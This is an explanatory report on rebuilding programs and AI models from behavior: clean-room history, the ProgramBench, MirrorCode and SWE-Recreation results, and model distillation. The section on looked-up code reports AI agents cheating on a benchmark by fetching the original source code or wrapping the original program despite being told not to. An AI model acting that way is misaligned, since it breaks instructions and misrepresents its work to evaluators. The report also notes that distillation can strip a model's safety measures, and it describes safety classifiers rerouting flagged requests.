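# Rebuilding software and AI models from specifications, tests and queries, and what this means for protecting them

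## What does it mean to rebuild a system from its behavior?

Rebuilding a system from its behavior means studying how it responds, rather than how it was built, to make a new system that does the same things. Programmers have copied each other's software this way since at least the early 1980s. AI agents, language models that can run commands and edit files on their own, now do much of the same work in hours or days. AI developers also train new models on the answers of existing ones.

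A simple example is jq, a command-line tool that extracts parts of data files. Suppose someone can run a copy of jq but can't read its code. They ask for the "name" field of a small file, and jq prints "Ada" in quotation marks. With the option `-r`, it prints the name without them. When they give it a broken file, they get an error message and a nonzero exit code, a number the program returns to signal that something went wrong. After enough of these tests and a careful reading of the manual, they could write their own program that does the same things.

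The code of jq is public, but Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, asked AI agents to rebuild jq and 199 other programs without seeing their code. They gave each agent the program's manual and a file it could run but not read, cut off its internet access, and let it write the new version in any programming language.

The agent can send inputs to the program and see what comes back, which is called query access, but it doesn't have the source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. *GitSwarm* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that build on one another's work, lists the printed output, error messages, exit behavior and timing as things a builder can observe. Yang and colleagues call the program an "opaque oracle". Running it shows the correct behavior for any input, but the builder has to choose which inputs to try.

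The manual is a specification, a statement of what the system should do. Specifications can be short. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) started with a 926-word specification of a coding agent. An existing agent wrote a first version from it, and that new agent then wrote a working version of itself from the same specification. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the thing worth keeping, since an agent can regenerate the code at any time. A coding agent is probably an easy case, though, because it's a fairly small program wrapped around a language model. Most of the difficulty is in building the model, which wasn't part of the rebuild.

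Another way to specify behavior is with a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the outputs that a correct program must produce. Yang and colleagues judged the rebuilt programs on held-out tests that the agents never saw, with a median of 770 per program. A program that accepts any line of ten ordinary keyboard characters has about 60 billion billion possible inputs, so even hundreds of tests cover very few of them, and two programs can agree on every test and still differ on other inputs.

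AI models also have source code, but most of their behavior comes from their weights, which RAND, a policy research organization, describes as the numbers that represent everything a model has learned. In a simple network, each layer takes a list of numbers *a* and computes *g*(*Aa* + *B*). Training sets the numbers in *A* and *B*, while *g* is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Large models have many billions of these trained numbers.

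Companies usually keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. The customer has query access, like the person with jq, but never holds the weights. People who own a copy of a program can often use a decompiler to translate its machine instructions back into approximate source code. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a program runs only on the seller's servers, an outsider can learn what it does but not see how.

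### Three kinds of copy

"Copy" can mean several things here. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the meanings for AI models, and its distinctions also apply quite well to ordinary programs.

The strictest kind of copy has the same internals, meaning the same source code or exactly the same weights. People can get one by stealing the files or finding them in a leak, but not from behavior alone. A single neuron from the common kind of network that Jagielski and colleagues studied shows why. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 2, add 1, replace a negative result with zero, and multiply what is left by 3. For an input of 1, it outputs 3 × (2 + 1) = 9. Doubling the first two numbers and halving the last gives 1.5 × (4 + 2) = 9, and the two versions agree on every other input as well. Rescaling any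 neuron this way by any positive factor leaves the network's behavior unchanged, and so does reordering the neurons, so infinitely many sets of weights behave identically. No amount of querying can reveal which set is on the server. Similarly, renaming every variable in a program changes its source code but not what its users see.

A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, whatever its internals look like. In principle, this is the most that anyone can get from input and output alone. Confirming that a copy is equivalent is close to impossible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, even for someone who has both sets of weights. They also construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, and a copier might need an astronomical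 number of queries to find one of those inputs. Someone copying a program with a secret command would face the same problem.

Other copies only need to perform about as well as the original on the tasks that matter to the copier. If the original fixes software bugs well, the copy should fix them about as well, but it can use a different method. Such a copy doesn't have to repeat the original's mistakes and might even outperform it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish this goal from what they call fidelity, which is agreement with the original on typical inputs, errors included. If a model misreads some handwritten sevens as ones, a high-fidelity copy misreads the same sevens, while a copy built for accuracy is meant to read them correctly.

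The main methods of copying aim at different places on this scale. A clean-room reimplementation, in which the people who write the new code never see the old code, aims at functional equivalence, at least as far as users would notice. It avoids matching internals on purpose, because freshly written code is what keeps the copier out of trouble. Model extraction, in the narrow sense, uses queries to recover a model's parameters or its exact input-output function. (Jagielski and colleagues use the term more loosely, for copies that match only in performance as well.)

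Distillation aims to produce a model that performs similarly to an existing one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, defines it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" so that the student learns the teacher's knowledge and abilities. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, and its weights will be different. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to calling this theft of a model for roughly that reason, since the distiller downloads neither weights nor source code and the teacher remains a black box.

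### The two-team clean room

The best-known clean rooms date from the 1980s, when companies wanted to sell computers that could run software written for the IBM PC. IBM had rushed its machine to market in 1981 and built it mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The exception was the BIOS, the built-in code that starts the computer and connects programs to the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had printed that code in a manual, so it was easy to get. Some firms copied it, and IBM sued several of them.

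Compaq, founded in 1982, used two programmers to rebuild IBM's code. In the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion recalled that one programmer read the code and wrote down what each part did. That programmer then passed the finished specification, as if "through a doorway or a window", to the second, who had never seen IBM's code and wrote new code from scratch. Compaq's lawyers had warned that anyone who had even glanced at the original could taint the project. The work took nine months. Rival machines ran most IBM PC software, but Compaq insisted on running all of it, which in effect made every program on the market a test. Canion doubted that customers would trust a computer that might fail on the next program they bought.

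Phoenix Technologies repeated the procedure in 1984 and chose its programmer even more carefully, picking someone who had experience with a Texas Instruments chip but had never worked with the Intel processor in IBM's machine. Phoenix also recorded everything that passed between the two sides. It then licensed the result to other manufacturers, with a $2 million insurance policy against copyright suits.

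Lawyers now call the people who read the original code the "dirty team" and the people who write the new code the "clean team". The law firm Reed Smith explains that the specification has to state what the software does without revealing how the code does it. It adds that documenting the process matters nearly as much as separating the teams, because the records let the copier prove later that the new code is independent. Most companies used to find it cheaper to buy a license than to do all this.

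A project can also do without a dirty team. Wine, which lets Windows programs run on other operating systems, forbids its contributors to disassemble Microsoft's code. A contributor who is unsure how a Windows function behaves writes a small test program and runs it on a Windows machine. Wine began in 1993 and took 15 years to reach version 1.0. Mandel and colleagues compare it with PhotoCraft, an imitation of Adobe Photoshop released in October 2026. PhotoCraft's developers used AI agents to build it from public documents and observed behavior. After about two weeks, it matched Photoshop's rendering on 146 of 170 test files. The comparison with Wine makes PhotoCraft look more finished than it is, since its developers rated it only 25 to 35% ready for daily professional work. Still, two weeks is very little time to get even that far with a program as large as Photoshop.

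### One agent in two sessions

People now use the term "clean room" more loosely for work by AI agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in early 2026, describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude model wrote a compiler for the C programming language. Nicholas Carlini, of Anthropic, called it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. However, the project did not have a separate reader and writer, as a traditional clean room does, and the agents could compare their results with those of GCC, an established C compiler.

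Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, found this setup odd because it kept documentation from the agents, while a human clean team would have had plenty. He tried a version closer to the original procedure, with the goal of building an emulator for the Z80, a 1970s processor used in home computers such as the ZX Spectrum. An emulator is a program that behaves like the chip, so it can run old software written for that chip.

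Sanfilippo began by writing a file in plain English that described the emulator he wanted, down to counting clock cycles and supporting the Z80 chip's unofficial instructions. The file also set rules for the agent, such as testing before saving any progress. Next he had a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search the internet for documentation on the chip and summarize it in factual notes. He supplied some test programs himself. Then he deleted the session, in case the agent had come across anyone's source code. A fresh session read the file and the notes and started programming. It was not allowed to go online or look for similar code on the disk, and Sanfilippo watched to make sure it stayed offline.

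The agent wrote about 1,200 lines of C in 20 to 30 minutes without help, and the code passed ZEXDOC and ZEXALL, two demanding test programs for the Z80. It worked in small steps, running tests and fixing bugs as it went. It then built a ZX Spectrum emulator the same way, but needed help simulating how games load from cassette, partly because it couldn't easily run the emulator and watch the screen.

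The first session did the job of Compaq's reader and passed its notes to the second, which did the job of the writer. But both sessions ran on a model that had almost certainly seen Z80 emulators in its training data, since programmers have published many of them. Deleting a session erases the conversation but leaves the model's weights unchanged. By the standard of Compaq's lawyers, the writer had already seen the code. Mandel and colleagues suspect that every AI clean room "may be at least a little dirty" for this reason, and the legal consequences are still unsettled.

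Sanfilippo answers that models can reproduce some famous texts and programs when asked, but don't normally produce copies of what they have seen. He points to the gradual way the agent worked, and to Carlini's compiler. The assembler was among the compiler's weakest parts, though it is a mechanical component that should have been easy for a model reproducing code from memory. He also asked fresh sessions of two coding agents to look for signs that the emulator was stolen, and they found none.

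That last check is weaker than it looks. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, gave agents the original code of six programs and asked for ground-up rewrites. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 still scored below 25% on a standard tool for detecting copied code. A better test, which Sanfilippo proposed but didn't have time to run, would be to repeat the experiment without documentation. If the agent did just as well, most of its knowledge of the chip must have come from training. That would matter beyond copyright, because success with a famous old processor would then be weaker evidence that an agent could rebuild a program nobody has written about.

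### What there is to copy in an AI system

A chatbot or coding agent has more parts than jq, and a copier might want any of them. The most obvious part is the model's weights, but there is also ordinary software that passes messages to the model, runs the commands it generates and controls what it is allowed to do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a three-layer permission system in Claude Code alone. This software can leak without the weights, as happened with Claude Code in March 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026) recounts that Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of its source code and that AI-made rewrites were online within 48 hours.

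Developers also write instructions, often called a system prompt, that the model receives before the user's message. Many add safety filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Copying the model's abilities doesn't automatically copy these instructions or filters. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distillation can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures.

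The remaining parts never reach the customer. They include the training code, which turns data and computing time into weights, and the collection of training tasks, each with a grader that scores the model's attempts. Developers call such collections reinforcement learning environments. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the field, describes what an environment contains in *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*: the documents and messages of an imaginary workplace, working imitations of commercial applications such as Salesforce, and tasks with checks attached. So imitating other companies' software is itself a step in training AI models. Environments are expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year.

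A thief who breaks into a company's servers might take any of these parts as files. A customer with an API key sees only the model's answers, but can collect many of them and train a new model on them. AI companies put much of their security effort into preventing theft from their servers. If a customer can copy the model's behavior through the API, what does securing the servers still protect?

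## How much of a program can AI agents rebuild without its source code?

AI agents can now rebuild many command-line programs well enough to pass nearly all of several hundred hidden tests, and sometimes every one. As recently as May 2026, when Yang and colleagues released ProgramBench, none of the nine models they tried could fully rebuild any of its 200 programs. Agents do much worse with apps they can see only on a screen.

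### How ProgramBench works

Each ProgramBench task starts from a project on GitHub, where programmers publish their code. The projects range from tools with a few hundred lines of code to FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the software that runs the programming language PHP. The median project has 8,635 lines. An AI agent compiles each project into an executable, the file that a user would run.

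Next, an agent writes the tests. Unlike the agent that will later rebuild the program, it can read the source code as well as run the program. It tries different inputs and records what the program prints, which exit code it returns and which files it creates. It also measures which lines of the source code its tests run, then writes more tests to reach the remaining lines. In a sample of 100 programs, the finished tests ran about 80% of the lines on average, but only 47% for FFmpeg.

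Some tests are so easy that a program that does nothing would pass them, such as those that only check that the program exits without an error. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the tests on a dummy program and deleted those it passed. They also deleted tests that the original program didn't pass every time.

The agent rebuilds the program in a separate environment. It gets the program and its manual, and sometimes sample files such as images. It has at most six hours to produce source code and a script that compiles it.

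A rebuilt program counts as "resolved" if it passes every test and as "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95% of them. With 770 tests, the median number, a program can fail 38 and still be almost resolved. Those failures might be slightly wrong error messages, or they might all come from one important feature that doesn't work. Passing every test is a very strict requirement. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass them all only about 46% of the time.

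The strict score would also be unfair if the tests checked behavior that no builder could discover. Yang and colleagues looked for this problem and found no test that used an undocumented option.

### Scores since May 2026

In the original experiments, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, almost resolved six programs (3%) and fully resolved none. Only two of the other eight models almost resolved any programs.

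These results went out of date within days. On the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues updated on May 11, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had almost resolved 27 of the 200 programs (13.5%) and fully resolved one, the first that any model had fully resolved (Snorkel AI, 2026). By October, the best system had almost resolved 141 programs (70.5%), according to copies of the leaderboard on other websites.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs ProgramBench separately and reports the strict score, which counts only programs that pass all their tests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 2%, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its successor, released in September, scored 7%, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Copies of Vals AI's leaderboard show a best score of 19%, or 38 programs, in November. That score isn't directly comparable with October's 70.5%, which counts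 programs that passed at least 95% of their tests and is not from Vals AI's runs.

The 2% score for Claude Fable 5 probably belongs to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, which are filters for dangerous topics such as hacking. When a classifier flags a request, the tester can send it to Opus 4.8 instead, and Vals AI did so. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, includes a chart showing that this happened at a rate of 100% on ProgramBench.

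The wording of the task may be to blame. The standard ProgramBench prompt tells the agent that it is in a "reverse-engineering benchmark" and has a compiled program to work on. Many attackers also reverse-engineer compiled programs to find security holes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, explains that this is why its safeguards still block the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, though they allow it in source code. ProgramBench doesn't ask for vulnerabilities, but a filter could easily mistake its task for a search for them. Vals AI still saw frequent refusals on hacking-related tasks when it tested Fable 5.1, and again let weaker models take over, so the 7% may be too low as well.

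### Longer runs and better workflows

The agents in the May experiments also stopped early. In 98% of 1,800 runs, the agent decided it was finished, usually long before the six hours were up. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 issued a median of 17 commands per program and typically wrote almost all of its code in one step. Claude Opus 4.7 did more, but its runs still cost only $3.81 on average, and that much work would be unlikely to produce a complete copy of PHP.

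Agents get far more time and money in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and programming language interpreters. As in ProgramBench, the agents work without the source code or the internet, and their programs must produce exactly the same output as the originals. Epoch AI holds back some tests so that an agent can't simply store the right answers in a table.

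One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the failed test was for an obscure command that edits date annotations. This would count as a failure under ProgramBench's strict scoring, but anyone using gotree for ordinary work would probably never notice the difference.

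The same model, Opus 4.7, fully resolved none of the ProgramBench tasks. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the programs are different and the MirrorCode agents had at least some tests. Still, Opus 4.7 spent about 66 times as much on gotree as on an average ProgramBench task, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

Larger programs take more time and money to rebuild. One run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600, with no human help. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs, and models must rebuild each one in two programming languages, usually Go and Ada. A model gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Epoch AI says the benchmark is not fully solved, even with these budgets.

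Developers can also train models for this kind of work. In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) turned 1,648 public projects into training tasks, each with an executable, documentation and tests. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on records of agents working on such tasks. The share of ProgramBench tests it passed rose from 34.87% to 42.84%.

A better workflow helped even more. Yang, Bao and colleagues had one agent session explore the original program and write down how it behaved. A second session wrote the code from these notes, without access to the original. Another session then compared the two programs and listed the differences for the next round of coding. Compaq used a similar arrangement in the 1980s to keep its programmer away from IBM's code, but Yang, Bao and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from losing track of its findings during a long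 job.

With this workflow and no extra training, the model passed 55.71% of the tests, more than Claude Opus 4.7 had in the original experiments. Adding the training raised this only to 56.25%. The experiment shows that a small model with weights anyone can download can match what the best model in the original experiments did a few months earlier, though a program that fails almost half of its tests is still a poor replacement for the original program.

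### Programs seen only on a screen

A command-line program is convenient to copy because it takes and returns text, so the agent can run thousands of commands and compare the results exactly. Most people, however, use programs with windows, buttons and menus. To copy one of these, the agent may have only a screen, a pointer and a keyboard, as a person would.

*SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions in November on 28 websites, such as Trello, Notion and Google Maps, and 26 Android apps. The agent explores the app through screenshots and builds a working replica. It gets no list of features and cannot see the web page's code or the messages the app exchanges with its server.

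Rebuilding can fail at three points here. The agent may never discover a feature, perhaps because it never opens the right menu. It may find the feature but misread it. For example, when a user ticks a box, the app might save the choice permanently or forget it when the page reloads, but a screenshot taken right after the click looks the same in both cases. Finally, the agent may understand the feature but fail to build it.

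To score the replicas, Xu and colleagues wrote 1,446 requirements, each a sequence of steps with an expected result. An AI judge tries each one on the replica and gives 1 point if the feature works, 0.5 if it partly works and 0.25 if it is only a placeholder. Xu and colleagues compared five AI systems on 42 of the apps. The best, built on the Chinese model Kimi K3, fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements, partly reproduced 52.2% and produced only placeholders for 15.9%, for an average score of about 0.53. The other four scored between 0.277 and 0.472.

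Kimi K3 lost points both in exploring and in building. In screenshots of its exploration, a second judge found signs that it had reached only 38% of the required features. This figure is rough because the judge saw only a sample of the screenshots and sometimes counted a feature as reached when the agent had tried just part of it. On the features it had reached, Kimi K3 scored only about 0.6 on average.

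On the websites, the agents were best at reproducing browsing and navigation, where the five systems averaged 0.487, and worst at automation and recurring events, where they averaged 0.058. This makes sense, because a rule that moves a card to another list on its due date does nothing visible until someone sets it up and the date arrives. The requirements for automation and recurring events came from only two websites, so that average could have been quite different with other apps. Features that depend on mathematics, such as the constructions in Desmos's geometry tool, also scored poorly, often even when the agent had evidently found them.

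Web games are easier to study because researchers can write the rules and therefore know exactly what an agent should find. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 25 games, each at five levels of difficulty. An agent plays a game through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, then submits a replica and a list of the rules it has worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.6% overall, and the other five models scored between 4% and 43%.

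All six models were better at copying a game's appearance than its rules. Qiao and colleagues traced most of the weaker models' failures to the exploration stage, before the models wrote any code. Harder levels add rules, such as keys that open particular locks or limits on the number of moves. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the scores of four weaker models fell by 33 to 63%, while Opus 4.8's score fell by less than 5%.

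Oddly, Opus 4.8 came last in SWE-Recreation. It took an average of 59 actions to explore each app, fewer than any other system, and rarely revised its first version. The two highest-scoring systems took 134 and 168 actions. Xu and colleagues warn that they ran each system only once per app and didn't test whether more exploration would raise the scores. But a model that can recover the rules of a game this well could probably score above 0.277 on ordinary apps if it explored more. The comparison also left out Anthropic's stronger Fable models, so 0.53 may not be the limit of what agents can do.

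### Remembered code

All the ProgramBench programs are public, and the models have probably seen the source code of many of them in training. They may therefore be drawing on memory, as the model may have done with Sanfilippo's Z80 emulator.

The rebuilt programs don't look much like the originals. Agents used the original's programming language in only half of the runs. Among the versions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median had 1,173 lines of code in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. So the agents weren't copying out the old code from memory. They may still have drawn on what they remembered of it, because Moumoula and colleagues found that agents given the source code could also produce rewrites that hardly resembled it.

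Yang and colleagues tried to make memory less useful by requiring agents to write in a different programming language from the original. Under this rule, the two strongest Claude models did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the remaining models' scores barely changed. If the agents had depended mainly on memory, more of them should have done worse. But the test isn't very sensitive, since a model that remembers a program in C may be able to translate it into Python. The rule also led many more agents to use Python, which could have helped some of them for reasons unrelated to memory.

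The evidence from MirrorCode is somewhat better. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that the models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did, so memorization seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Epoch AI expects the results to carry over to code that models have never seen, but it can't rule out that memorization helped. It also asked for every program in Ada, which is a useful precaution because models have seen much less Ada than Go.

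Memory of source code matters less for some of the screen-based tasks. Companies such as Notion don't publish their products' code, though a model may know the products well from manuals and reviews. The harder levels of GameReplica change familiar games, so an agent that relied on the usual rules would get them wrong. Scores on these benchmarks are lower than recent scores for command-line programs, but that doesn't show how much memory contributes, because agents also have a harder time discovering what a program does when they can see only its screen.

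### Looked-up code

An agent with internet access can download the source code, which is easier than remembering it. In an early trial of ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the project it was supposed to rebuild and copied the source from GitHub. Yang and colleagues then tried to prevent this by telling agents with internet access not to look for the code, and had nine AI judges read the record of each run.

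A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for the much weaker GPT-5 mini. Most of the flagged agents looked up the source code, either on GitHub or by installing the program with a package manager, a tool that downloads software automatically. A few submitted a thin wrapper that ran the original program.

The percentages are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. Some cases are unclear. For example, while rebuilding a tool called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code of public libraries it found on the disk, but not the code of handlr itself. Five judges counted this as cheating and four didn't. After these trials, Yang and colleagues decided to block internet access completely.

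So cheating of this kind can't explain the scores in their paper, but it is a serious problem for claims made outside a benchmark. If someone reports that an agent with internet access rebuilt an open-source program, readers need a record of the run to tell whether the agent rebuilt the program or found the existing code. The problem is smaller for a program whose code has never been public, because there is less for the agent to find.

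### Programs that are still hard to copy

In May, agents did best on small tools such as fzf, which filters lists as the user types. They did worst on large programs such as FFmpeg and PHP, and on typst, which typesets documents. John Yang and colleagues found that every model struggled with nearly the same programs. Large and complicated programs therefore probably make up most of the 59 that the best system in October had neither resolved nor almost resolved. Yang doesn't expect these programs to remain too hard for models. He told Snorkel AI that he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, but that a model perhaps could.

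A copy with a high score can also have important weaknesses. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass every test and still run much slower than the original. That might be acceptable for a tool used once a day on a small file, but speed is much of the value of a database or a video converter, and engineers have often spent years improving it. The agents' code may also be harder to maintain, since they tend to put most of it in one or a few files.

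The benchmarks leave out much of what a competitor to an online service would need. Xu and colleagues don't score payments, live data or collaboration features, because an agent can't faithfully rebuild these on one machine. Even a replica of Google Maps that met every requirement would lack Google's map data and the servers that keep it up to date, which an agent can't get by clicking through the app.

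## What do documentation, tests and queries each give away, and what do they leave hidden?

A builder without the source code can read a program's documentation, study its tests if they are public, and run the program to see what it does. How much the builder learns from each depends on what they already know.

Suppose an online shop's program uses an order's total to decide whether it ships free, and totals are whole numbers of dollars from 1 to 1,000. Shipping could be free or not at each total, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, a number with 302 digits. If we learn from the help page that orders at or above some minimum ship free, but not what the minimum is, only 1,000 rules remain, one for each possible minimum.

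The builder can now find the minimum with at most ten queries, by trying $500 and then halving the remaining range each time. Two tests would be enough if they show that shipping is charged on a $49 order and free on a $50 order. Without the help page, the same two tests would cover only two of the 1,000 totals. The builder needs the documentation to know what kind of rule to look for, and tests or queries to fill in the details.

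### Documentation

Manuals for real programs leave out many more details than the shop's help page. The readme for gomplate, a ProgramBench program that fills in text templates with data, explains what the tool is for and gives a few examples. It doesn't cover the exact behavior and error messages of each function in the program's large library, which includes functions for mathematics, networking and encryption.

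In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) had one agent write better documentation before another agent wrote any code, much as in the ProgramGym workflow. The first agent gets the manual and can query the program. It tries values at the edge of what the program accepts, causes errors on purpose, combines options, and compares the outputs for slightly different inputs. It then writes a specification with six headings, including output format, error patterns and edge cases. The second agent writes the new program from this specification, and can still run the original when something is unclear. Chen and colleagues banned decompilers and source code downloads, and scored any run that broke these rules as zero.

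The comparison runs used the usual setup, in which a single agent switches between exploring and coding as it sees fit. On gomplate, a GPT-5.5 agent found an index of all the function groups early in its run, but six of the groups never came up again. The finished program lacked all six and failed 126 tests as a result.

Writing the specification first raised the average share of ProgramBench tests that GPT-5.5 passed from 59.0% to 65.1%. Across four models, the gains ranged from 2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues report as 6.9 to 21.3% of each model's starting score. The number of programs on which GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 3 to 13 out of 200.

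The new method also cost more, at $5.85 per program compared with $2.54 for GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues argue that a bigger budget alone wouldn't have helped, because the single agents always stopped by choice, long before they reached their limits. But that doesn't show whether more work would have improved their results. A fairer comparison would have sent the single agent back to work until it had cost as much as the new method, and they don't report one.

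In a sample of 50 tests that the new programs failed, programming mistakes caused more failures than flaws in the specification. In 26 cases, the specification was right but the agent wrote faulty code. In 20, the specification left out the behavior, got it wrong or described it too vaguely. The other four failures came from the test environment.

A builder with a good enough specification doesn't need to run the original. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an empty folder and a written specification for each of 186 software projects, with no original program to run and no internet access. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 13 models, passed every hidden test on 67.7% of the projects. The median specification had about 17,000 characters (under 3,000 words), while the median original project had 7,360 lines of code.

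These specifications are much better than ordinary manuals, and few companies would publish anything this precise about a product they wanted to protect. Software engineers wrote the tests first, with help from a language model, then wrote the specification to match. Every behavior the tests check must appear in the specification or follow from a common convention. Ding and colleagues also had AI reviewers look for gaps, and ran agents on the tasks to find tests that rejected reasonable programs.

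GPT-5.5 fully rebuilt 46.1% of these projects, but only one of the 200 programs in ProgramBench. The better specifications probably explain some of the difference, but these projects also have a median of only 38 tests, and it is much easier to pass every test when there are fewer.

### Tests

A test suite specifies behavior case by case, and it also lets an agent check its own code. The agent can run the suite, see which tests fail, change the code and try again without waiting for a person to judge the result.

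Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites, took advantage of this in February 2026 when it rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Its competitor Vercel maintains Next.js and sells hosting for it. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes directing the project alone at Cloudflare, using about $1,100 worth of Anthropic's Claude. Claude wrote almost all the code for the replacement, called vinext.

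Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, then assigned it one small task at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests, and Faulkner ran the test suite. If a test failed, Claude received the error message and tried again. The suite grew to more than 1,700 ordinary tests and 380 browser tests, some of them taken directly from the Next.js project. At the end of the week, vinext covered 94% of the functions and settings that Next.js offers to developers.

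However, Claude had more than documentation and tests to work from. Next.js is open source, and Faulkner sometimes saw Claude read the framework's internal code to track down a bug. Claude also knew Next.js well from its training, and an existing tool called Vite already handled much of the hard part. Faulkner thinks the project would have gone much worse without good documentation, a thorough test suite, Vite or a recent model.

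The first version was also far from finished. Cloudflare announced that customers were already running vinext in production, but Gergely points out in *The Pulse* that this referred to a beta version of a government website. Seven months later, at the end of September, Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) introduced a version that the company called production-ready.

Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, concluded that a comprehensive test suite is enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch. vinext is only weak evidence for this, since Claude could also read the original code. Still, the idea worried companies that make money from open-source software. tldraw, which develops a drawing library, jokingly proposed moving its tests to a private repository, and Willison reported this as a real plan before adding a correction. A tldraw maintainer explained that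 moving the tests would slow development, and that the company's value lay in making good new product decisions.

SQLite, a widely used database, is free for anyone to use or copy, but its developers keep one of its test suites private. SQLite's *TH3* describes this suite, which outsiders can use only if they buy a license. The developers began writing it in 2008, partly because aircraft manufacturers wanted software that met strict testing standards, so it wasn't a response to AI agents. Keeping it private wouldn't hinder those agents much either, because SQLite also has a public suite with 51,445 test cases, slightly more than the 50,362 in the private one.

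Anyone who can run a program can write tests for it by trying inputs and recording the results. But they don't know which inputs are worth trying, and the original developers often do. The SQLite developers, for instance, don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would catch it. After many years, a test suite built this way covers many unusual situations in which the program once failed.

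### How many examples does it take to identify a program?

Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied a simplified version of this question in the 1990s. In their version, a teacher knows the correct function, and a learner knows only that it belongs to a certain class of functions. The teacher picks some inputs and shows the learner the correct outputs. These examples are sufficient if no other function in the class fits all of them. The teaching dimension of the class is the fewest examples that suffice for the hardest function to teach.

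For the shop's minimum order, the teaching dimension is 2, because the teacher only has to show the largest total that doesn't ship free and the smallest one that does. If the learner knows nothing about the rule, the class contains all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions and the teaching dimension is 1,000, because the teacher has to show every total.

Now suppose the shop never ships anything free, except possibly to customers who enter a secret voucher code. There is at most one such code. Codes have eight characters, each chosen from 32 letters and digits, so there are 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. If a working code exists, a single test with that code identifies the rule. But if none exists, the teacher has to show all 1.1 trillion codes being rejected, since any code left out might be the one that works. The teaching dimension of this class is therefore about 1.1 trillion.

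A single line in a test suite can reveal a program's secret if whoever wrote the test knew about it. But no realistic test suite can show through examples alone that a program has no secrets.

The SQLite developers check how well their tests identify the program by damaging it on purpose, a method called mutation testing. A script changes one branch instruction, where the program chooses between two paths, so that it always takes the same path. The script then runs the private test suite on the damaged version. If every test passes, the tests can't distinguish that version from SQLite, even though its machine code differs. SQLite has more than 20,000 branch instructions, and the script tries two changes to each.

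Since 2009, every release of SQLite has had full branch coverage, which means that the tests make each branch in the code go both ways at least once. Researchers later used fuzzers, tools that generate huge numbers of strange inputs, and still found crashes and wrong answers. Manuel Rigger found many incorrect results, mostly in obscure situations involving conversions between data types. Running every branch evidently doesn't test every combination of branches and data.

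### What a passed test suite proves

Suppose a copy passes all 770 tests, the median number in ProgramBench. If the tests are independent random samples of the program's inputs, a copy that gives the wrong result on a fraction *e* of those inputs has a probability of (1 − *e*)⁷⁷⁰ of passing them all. This probability falls to 5% when *e* is about 0.0039, so a perfect score rules out an error rate above roughly 0.4%, at 95% confidence.

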